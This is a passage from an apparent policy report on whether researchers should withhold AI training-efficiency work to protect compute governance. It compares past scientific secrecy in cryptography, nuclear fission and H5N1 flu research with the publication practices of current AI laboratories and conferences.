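Announcing the danger while keeping the details secret has caused problems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how experts tried to work out what the laboratories had found. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, for example, inferred a likely target from the codes the NSA had singled out in its guidance. Defenders can't prioritise repairs if they don't know what is broken, while a capable attacker may learn from the same clues where to look. Soghoian, an independent security expert, also fears that organisations will rush the transition and take important systems offline by mistake.

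Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports part of what the companies did. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says that researchers whose discovery threatens systems in use should coordinate with the government and allow time for repairs. But Goldwasser opposes slowing the research itself, because people have reason to trust a code only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

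Soghoian, another critic, made the argument about foreign competition more bluntly, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that if researchers can't look for flaws, American consumers, companies and the government itself will be more exposed to attack. One of the Reuters sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems at full speed, which nobody outside them knows, such a pause uses up about two thirds of the lead.

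### How far the comparison goes

Open cryptography also made it harder for intelligence agencies and police to read messages, which is why the NSA resisted strong codes. Many people now think losing that access was worth it, because the same codes protect bank payments, medical records and private conversations. If cryptographers were right to publish anyway, perhaps AI researchers should not be deterred by their work's effect on compute governance either.

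Secret discoveries don't stay unique for long in a field that others have entered. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, found the essentials of RSA in 1973 and kept them secret until 1997, but a group at MIT found them independently in 1977. The American experience also suggests that governments control products more easily than papers. Export licensing affected software that millions of people used, while voluntary review altered a handful of articles. For AI, this favours relying on controls on chips, because people can't copy chips over the internet as they copied Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP. It offers less support for trying to protect those controls by restraining the papers that weaken them.

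The two cases differ most in their benefits. Encryption makes each person who uses it safer, whatever the government does. A study for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warned in 1981 that vulnerable civilian communications might increasingly threaten national security. The warning proved correct long after the export rules had gone, when researchers found in 2015 that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak codes from the 1990s that had remained in the software. A cheaper way to train a model may help safety research, but it does not protect anyone from a dangerous model that somebody else trains with it.

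Goldwasser's argument from scrutiny applies to AI governance in one respect. A government that plans to rely on a limit on bandwidth between chips should want experts to look for ways around the limit before it signs a treaty, just as people about to adopt a cipher benefit when somebody breaks it first. But the AI companies gave officials this kind of warning in private, and a researcher with a new optimiser could do the same.

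Secrecy about a broken code can also have an end date, because replacements already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to them by the first half of 2027. Once most users have switched, the weakness will matter much less, although an attacker who has stored old messages could still read them. Compute governance has no tested replacement, so a researcher who withholds an efficiency method can't expect to release it harmlessly on a date set in advance.

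Hellman couldn't find out what the NSA wanted him to avoid, because the agency could hardly list the dangerous topics without revealing what it knew. By contrast, compute thresholds, chip rules and proposals for verifying treaties are mostly public, so safety-minded AI researchers can work out which of them an efficiency paper would weaken. They can also discuss this with people who have nothing to gain from spying on them. The NSA stood to gain from weak civilian codes, so Davida's suspicion of it was reasonable.

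Finally, a mistaken decision to publish was less dangerous in cryptography than it might be in AI. When strong encryption spread, intelligence agencies turned to other methods, such as breaking into devices and obtaining data from companies. Outsiders can't measure how much information the agencies lost, but they had decades to adapt. If easier training allowed someone to build a catastrophically dangerous model, governments might have no such time. People who think this is unlikely will find the precedent of cryptography more persuasive.

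## What happened when biologists and physicists held results back?

The pressure to withhold results in nuclear physics came from the scientists themselves, whereas in cryptography it came from an intelligence agency that stood to gain from secrecy. The physicists' first attempt failed in 1939, but a year later they had stopped nearly all American publication on uranium fission without any law requiring it. In 2011, an American advisory board asked two teams of flu researchers to leave dangerous details out of their papers, but the plan failed within four months. American policy has since focused on which experiments the government will fund.

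### Szilard's campaign

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released more than one new neutron, those could split further atoms, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, saying that physicists might soon have to stop publishing on the subject.

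Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article based on the physicists' letters and on interviews, describes how close the plan came to working. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard with "Nuts!" By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission releases neutrons, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought publication was basic to science, but he accepted a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers back. Niels Bohr agreed to help, as did leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the journal's editor. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date so that nobody lost credit, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

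Joliot's group refused in April. It had already published the discovery of the neutrons in *Nature*. Its members disliked secrecy on principle, and they needed to be first with results to raise money for nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting, and they expected private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. A garbled American press report had also convinced them that the Washington group had announced the same discovery. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account from 1945, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* instead. Szilard wanted the Columbia group to keep withholding its results, because it could read Joliot's while Joliot could not read Columbia's, but his colleagues gave up and published.

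On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each split atom releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. According to Weart, it prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments, which then began to support nuclear research.

### The reference committee

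European scientists stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the government to organise secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also proposed paying young physicists who held work back, because their careers depended on publishing.

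In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of neptunium, an element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons. They had not seen its relevance to bombs. Louis Turner of Princeton had just withheld a paper predicting that the same process would lead to another new element, which would split as easily as the rare form of uranium. That element was plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested about the Berkeley paper.

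Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, part of the American academy of sciences, then organised the secrecy. He wrote to journal editors proposing that they send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee cleared the harmless papers for publication and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research.

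The second attempt succeeded in 1940, when France was falling to the Germans. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also had an official position and the journals' cooperation, whereas in 1939 Joliot had heard only from refugees without institutional backing. The size of the field doesn't explain the different outcome, because the physicists were much the same people in both years.

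### The graphite measurement

Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so that they split more atoms. The two main candidates were heavy water, which is rare, and graphite, a common form of carbon. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but withheld it when a senior colleague asked.

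German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption later that year and got a figure that was much too high. They turned to heavy water instead, but never had enough of it. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Soviet scientists at first neglected carbon too, as did the French physicists who fled to Britain.

The historian Mark Walker, who worked from the German records, gives the faulty measurement less weight. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had told the army that impurities in the graphite could explain the high figure. Officials decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much, and they could get heavy water from occupied Norway. In early 1942 the army also concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it did not pay for the enormous factories needed to build one. Fermi's figure might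 still have changed the choice of moderator, because it would have replaced Hanle's suspicion with a reliable number. Withholding it probably delayed German work on a reactor, but it is much less clear that it kept Germany from building a bomb.

The Germans already had the idea of using carbon but lacked a reliable measurement. Similarly, a small group may know of a training method but be unable to test it at scale. A researcher who has published an idea may therefore still have something important to withhold.

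Fission secrecy kept knowledge from Germany while the United States built the bomb as fast as it could, which is not what safety-minded AI researchers usually mean by restraint. A company that keeps a training method secret can likewise still use it to get further ahead. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer printed anything on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

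### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had obtained a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus. The US government had paid for both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

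American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish both papers without the information needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for holding back publicly funded results after they had been submitted.

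Fouchier objected that countries with H5N1 outbreaks needed to know which mutations to look for, so they could act quickly if the mutations appeared in birds. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he also argued that terrorists had much easier options than building this virus.

In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to allow time for debate. The pause lasted a year. It applied to new experiments, so it did not settle what to do with the finished papers. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* treats the episode as exceptional in a field where reviewers had seldom judged research to be of concern.

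In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts. The board endorsed Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, subject to further revision, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

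The Dutch government also held that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the revised manuscript to *Science* in Washington, under European rules on technology with military uses. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. His employer challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a district court ruled that the exemption for basic scientific research did not cover the paper, and in 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds without deciding whether the exemption applied. Researchers outside the United States therefore can't assume that their export rules exempt a manuscript as the American ones do.

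### Why redaction failed

The board changed its mind partly because the revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous than it had thought. Board member Ken Berns, a geneticist, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. There was no good international way to get the missing details to people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on".

The board had always wanted people with a legitimate need to have the details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, check their credentials, send them the details and keep them from passing these on. Those with a legitimate need included vaccine developers and the staff of surveillance laboratories in every country with infected birds. Only months earlier, governments had agreed through the World Health Organization to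 provide flu viruses in return for a share of the benefits. A country that had supplied samples could reasonably object if Americans decided who could read the results.

Export law made selective sharing harder, because sharing details that American scientists had agreed not to publish might have required a licence for each foreign reader. It was also late to keep the results secret, since Fouchier had described his in Malta and both papers' co-authors, editors and reviewers had the full text.

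### Gain-of-function policy after 2012

In this debate, gain-of-function research means experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. American policy on this research has changed repeatedly since the flu papers, and so has the number of projects the policy affects.

| Measure | What it covered | Projects reviewed or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS | 21 halted, of which 10 later resumed |
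| Review framework, December 2017 | Proposals expected to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | 3 reviewed by 2022 |
| Policy of May 2024 | More pathogens, in two tiers of risk | Overtaken by the 2025 order |
| Executive order, May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly defined | More than 40 suspended, 172 more flagged |
| Policy of July 2026 | Seven kinds of outcome, for any pathogen | Earlier suspensions still in force in November 2026 |

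The 2017 framework ended the funding pause and required a committee at the health department to review dangerous proposals before the government funded them. But the committee saw only the proposals that funding agencies sent it, so the framework depended heavily on how those agencies interpreted the definition of a dangerous proposal. For example, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, did not refer a grant for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people.

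The 2024 policy was meant to fix this with clearer and broader categories. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus but regretted that the public would learn little about individual projects. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

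NIH (2025) announced that it would not accept requests for exceptions. By July it had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for such research. Twelve of these fell under a clause about making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used ordinary genetic methods to study how the bacterium resists drugs or survives the immune system, and some tried to weaken it.

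The group also cites a report that NIH's deputy director added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's own reviewers had considered safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's reply that leadership had asked for every project that could fall under the definition and that staff had wrongly shortened the list.

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Projects that might produce one of these outcomes, but aren't likely to, can get funding after a single national body reviews them. Researchers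 must certify that their work is not covered, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of these certifications each year. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The new wording has not ended the dispute over definitions. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says officials could apply the policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy would hamper responses to future outbreaks.

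The review body was due by mid-October. One passage of the policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance, and another gave them until mid-January. In late November, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still recorded the earlier NIH projects as paused until NIH had its own rules.

### Review before funding or before publication?

The board's request in 2011 was the only one of these measures that concerned papers already written. By then the viruses existed and could escape from a laboratory whether or not journals published the papers, and the scientists had spent years on the work. A reviewer who sees a proposal can ask for a safer experiment with little loss to anyone, and a funder can refuse to pay. The 2026 policy places almost no limits on publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review of risky manuscripts, and ASPR's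 summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says the policy is not intended to impede researchers' ability to publish.

Review before funding misses results that nobody expected. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that, while trying to make mice infertile, they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. The Berkeley physicists who published on neptunium would have passed any early review, because they did not know their work was relevant to bombs. A funder also controls only its own money. The 2026 policy cannot stop privately funded projects without further legislation. *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) describes worldwide oversight of such research as overwhelmingly national and fragmented.

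These gaps would be larger for efficiency work. Companies pay for much of it, and about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed so few chips that a researcher might not have to ask anyone for money. The request for thousands of chips to test a method at full scale is the stage that resembles a grant application. Before the test runs, whoever allocates those chips can ask how the result would affect compute governance.

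"Risky" efficiency research would also be harder to define. A definition covering anything that lowers the cost of training would include most of the field's systems research, and the projects it harmed would resemble the tuberculosis projects. A narrower definition, covering only methods that cut the bandwidth needed between sites at least tenfold, would include DiLoCo but miss a new attention kernel and a long series of papers that each halved the bandwidth. Proposals to ban some AI research face the same choice between a broad definition and a narrow one.

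### How efficiency work compares

| | Fission, 1939–40 | H5N1, 2011–12 | Efficiency work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researchers** | Two groups on the key neutron experiment in early 1939 | Two laboratories, and about 40 people in the pause | Few groups in training over slow links, many in kernels and compression |
| **Commercial value** | Distant, though the French hoped for nuclear power | Small | Immediate savings |
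| **Path to harm** | A state builds a bomb | The virus escapes, or somebody releases it | Somebody uses the method to build a dangerous model that governments can't find or stop |
| **Replication** | A difficult measurement, then a huge industrial project | Skilled virologists with a suitable laboratory | Easy with released code, but large runs still need many chips |

The number of groups matters because one refusal can be enough to break a voluntary pause. If each group independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to stay silent, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for five groups and 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, for 40. Real groups influence each other, which is how 40 flu researchers managed to pause for a year. Most people in their field knew each other and depended on a few public funders. Researchers on communication-efficient training might have managed a similar pause in 2023. A pause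 would be much harder to arrange now, because the start-ups working on such training answer to investors and some want to weaken control over compute.

Commercial value can be a reason to publish or to keep results secret. Joliot's group needed to publish to attract money for nuclear power, and academics still need papers to get jobs and grants. But a company that keeps an efficient training method secret saves money while its competitors don't, so it may not need to be persuaded to withhold it. The public then can't easily tell whether the company is keeping the method secret for safety or for commercial advantage.

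The harm from an efficiency paper is the least direct of the three, which weakens the case for withholding one. A flu virus could start a pandemic by itself, while a better optimiser does damage only if someone with enough chips misuses it and the means of governance it weakened would otherwise have stopped them. Less direct harm is also harder to organise against. In early 1939, even as Hitler's army advanced, Szilard could not persuade Fermi and Joliot to take a remote danger seriously enough.

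Redaction may suit efficiency work better than it suited virology. The people who needed the flu details worked in dozens of countries, and they needed exactly the dangerous ones. Only a few officials and verification researchers need to know about a new training method, and they can mostly do without the technical details. But other readers could still reconstruct many methods from a description and test the simpler ones on a handful of chips, without a secure laboratory.

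## What do AI laboratories and conferences do now?

No government reviews efficiency papers before they appear, so companies and researchers decide what to publish. The leading American laboratories now keep most of their training methods secret, mainly to stop competitors from using them, while some Chinese competitors describe theirs in detail. Few organisations have withheld AI research mainly for safety.

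### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that some papers now have to wait six months and that authors need several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers block other papers entirely.

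The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025), who said the aim was to protect the company's lead. Google had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," one current researcher said (Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). Former researchers added that DeepMind had held back results showing weaknesses in Google's own models and in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). None of the reported reasons concerns danger to the public.

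DeepMind has nevertheless kept publishing its work on training across data centres. The paper on Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets distant sites train one model over ordinary links, came out in 2026, after the rules had tightened. Managers may not have considered it strategic, or they may have held it for six months first. Either way, a review meant to protect Google's products didn't stop the kind of paper that most worries people who design bandwidth limits.

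Even when a six-month embargo applies, it may delay a method by less than six months, because somebody else may publish first. If others are equally likely to find and publish the method at any time, with a median wait of six months, the embargo delays publication by 4.3 months on average, and permanent secrecy would delay it by 8.7. If the median wait is five years, the embargo's average delay is still only 5.8 months, while permanent secrecy would delay publication by about seven years. A six-month embargo therefore gives up most of the possible delay in fields with few competitors, where withholding could delay publication the longest.

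The rules may also have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports data from the company Zeki showing that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only two for each one who left. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

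This is weak evidence that the rules made people leave. The comparison starts almost two years before the newspaper's report, and the current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed blamed rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which is not known for publishing its training methods. Anthropic hired 22 people for each departure in 2025, so researchers evidently will work under secrecy, though some who joined DeepMind for its open research may resent the change.

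### OpenAI from GPT-2 to the present

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its staff to publish. In its 2018 charter, it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing over time. In February 2019, in the first prominent case of withholding work, it announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions, citing the risk that people would use the largest to produce deceptive text. It released the others over the next nine months, and by November had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

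Two graduate students released their own copy of the full-sized model that August, after using about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also announced a copy but decided not to release it after talking with OpenAI and others. OpenAI had withheld the finished model and its training code, but the paper described the method well enough for students to follow.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the model's size, training compute, data and training techniques, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that safety would matter more later.

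OpenAI now publishes selectively. In August 2025 it released the parameters of two language models, its first such release since GPT-2. It stored most of the parameters at about 4 bits each, so the larger model, which has 117 billion, fits on one 80 GB chip. The accompanying documents describe the models' design but give few details of how OpenAI trained them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses they found in 2026, which is a much clearer case of withholding information to prevent harm.

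Few of OpenAI's staff write traditional scientific papers. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in *China Science Daily*, describes a study of 317 AI companies that had been worth over $1 billion while private. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more, yet OpenAI received nearly 40% of all citations in the study. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now present their work, so it understates how much they disclose.

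### Anthropic's policy on capabilities research

Anthropic has given the clearest safety reason for withholding efficiency work. Its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* defines capabilities research as work that makes AI better at tasks in general, including methods that make language models more efficient. Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish such research because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities progress.

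Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is consistent with that policy, but also with ordinary commercial secrecy. When the evaluator METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company redacted evidence that could help other developers. It could have done this to slow the field or to stay ahead of competitors.

The two motives also conflict when outsiders want to check a company's safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them might take secrets to rivals. Another person told Reuters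 that the information companies want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it could require narrow redactions in METR's reports but not veto them.

### Loss curves without methods

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that laboratories had usually kept secret. On 22 November, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) concedes that competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands, but considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December.

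Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 models on unseen code from the company's own software. The loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. They found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, therefore fell by about 2% a year at first and 14% a year afterwards.

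Competitors can learn from such figures without seeing any method. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's release as confirmation that pre-training still brings gains. That could persuade a company that had given up on pre-training to invest in it again. Anthropic's curve revealed three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model is well ahead of the company's best public one.

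But nobody can reproduce the gains just by looking at a curve, and outsiders disagree about what caused them. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that publicly known events explain most of OpenAI's jump. gw thinks the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of computing power. The steep curve would then reflect catching up rather than a lasting acceleration. Both companies plotted loss against time instead of compute, so the curves don't separate better methods from larger training runs.

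Published loss figures are also hard to compare. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that even similar models get different scores if they divide text into tokens differently. The figures also leave out reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

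Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed out on X that most of the company's 2026 models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, 机器之心 reports. This was probably Anthropic's most useful disclosure for a regulator, and it included no instructions that competitors could use to build such models.

### Why DeepSeek and Moonshot publish

DeepSeek publishes much of what American companies withhold. It writes detailed reports on its models, and in February 2025 it released several of its own programs, including a fast attention kernel and software for exchanging data between chips. In a 2024 interview, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that the company's lasting strength was its team. He added that the company lost little by publishing and that its engineers were proud when others followed their work. DeepSeek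 still withholds some things, including most of its training data.

Moonshot has helped turn an optimiser tested on small models into one that others can trust at scale. The researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators published the optimiser, Muon, in late 2024. Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) described two adjustments for larger models and reported that Muon then needed about half as much compute as the standard optimiser. The company also released its code. If efficiency otherwise improves 6× a year, a twofold gain equals 141 days of progress.

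The real gain may be smaller. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a Stanford study, tuned the standard optimiser more carefully and found that the advantage of methods like Muon shrank from 1.4× at 100 million parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. A gain of 1.1× is worth only 19 days. Outsiders could make this correction because the method was public.

Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, wrote after the company released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 that openness had brought a small company attention it would not otherwise have had. Outside programmers had also produced a 4-bit version of the model within a day. Wong added that open release forces a company to meet a higher technical standard because others can check the results. These are sensible reasons for a company trying to catch up, which has less to lose from imitation than a leader does. An appeal to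 protect American export controls is unlikely to change them.

### MIRI and Conjecture

In November 2018, MIRI adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI worried that a better theoretical understanding of AI would also help people build more powerful systems. It also hoped researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish.

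Two years later MIRI announced that the research it began in 2017 had largely failed. It has since moved most of its effort to policy and public communication, including the treaty that would ban publication of some efficiency research. MIRI did not blame secrecy for the failure. But outsiders never saw most of the work, so they can't tell whether criticism would have improved it or whether publishing it would have done harm.

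Connor Leahy, who had decided not to release the copy of GPT-2, co-founded the London company Conjecture in 2022. That July the company published its internal policy on information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. The policy classed projects as secret (known only to named people), private (open to particular groups) or public. It was meant mainly to prevent the spread of insights that could speed up the development of powerful AI.

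In 2023 Conjecture turned to building AI systems from parts that people can understand, and Leahy became better known as a campaigner for limits on AI. That year, anonymous critics judged the company's published research weak. Conjecture may have had better work, but it could hardly answer them with research it was keeping secret. A large company can point to its products, but a small organisation that withholds its results needs other ways to convince funders and recruits that it is worth supporting.

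### What conferences ask of authors

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring papers to include a statement on their broader impacts. It replaced the statement with a checklist the next year. The checklist asks whether authors have discussed the possible negative effects of their work, and whether they have safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Reviewers can refer a paper to ethics specialists, who advise the organisers.

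The accompanying guidance exempts most efficiency work from having to discuss such effects. Authors should point out a direct path to harm, such as the possibility that a better image generator could produce convincing fakes. But they needn't mention that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" could help people train such a generator faster.

ICML, another large conference, has required an impact statement since 2024 but offers authors a standard sentence saying that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers suggest this sentence for papers that have the same effects as machine learning in general, and an author presenting a new training method could reasonably use it.

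In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, asked researchers to disclose likely harmful consequences and research leaders to consider them early in a project. It also asked conferences to set up a separate review for papers that raise concerns. These recommendations are voluntary. They are broad enough to include a method's effect on regulation, but they don't mention it.

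| Policy | Main stated reason | Would it cover a new method for training across distant sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Competition | Only if managers think it would help rivals |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Slower progress in capabilities | Probably, as efficiency research |
| MIRI, 2018 | Safety | Yes, unless MIRI decided to release it |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Safety | Yes, if it could speed up powerful AI |
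| NeurIPS checklist | Harm to society | No, if it is a generic training method |
| ICML statement | Harm to society | Only if authors choose to discuss it |
| Partnership on AI, 2021 | Harm to society | Possibly, but only as advice |

None of these policies treats weakening a regulation as a harm in itself. Anthropic's policy would cover many papers that weaken regulations, but only because they also advance capabilities. It might not cover a method that makes training less efficient overall but much harder to detect.

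The organisers of an international conference would struggle to fill this gap. They would have to decide which regulations deserve protection, and an author in Shanghai might welcome a method that weakens American export controls. The organisers would also often act too late, since many authors post a preprint before they submit the paper.

### Does commercial secrecy do the same job?

For commercial reasons, AI companies already keep many more efficiency methods secret than safety-minded researchers could by themselves. They have little reason to give their methods away. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still profit from its patent, but Google patented parts of the transformer and nobody paid to use it, according to experts whom 许 quotes. If a method would mainly help small developers train dangerous models, keeping it secret slows them, whatever the company's motive.

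However, companies withhold research to protect their own interests, so they may still publish work that is dangerous to others. Google, for example, lets competitors read about training across distant sites, while its embargo covers papers that might make its products look bad. Companies also keep using the methods they withhold, so Pilz, Heim and Brown's performance effect remains. Because those methods are secret, regulators see less of what the leading companies are doing.

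The secrets also don't stay in one company. Nolan reports that about 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. They take what they know with them, so methods can spread among the leading companies while universities and small companies go without. The chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai complained to The Next Web about this loss of access when DeepMind tightened its rules. But when DeepSeek or Moonshot finds a similar method, smaller developers still get it.

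Secrecy hinders scrutiny most when companies hide the effects of a method as well as the method itself. Outsiders often overestimated the training compute of Claude models until Anthropic disclosed how low it was, so officials had little reason to suspect that most of the 2026 releases fell below California's threshold. A researcher who kept the same methods secret to protect compute thresholds would have wanted regulators to know from the start that these models fell below the threshold.

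## What can a researcher do between publishing everything and publishing nothing?

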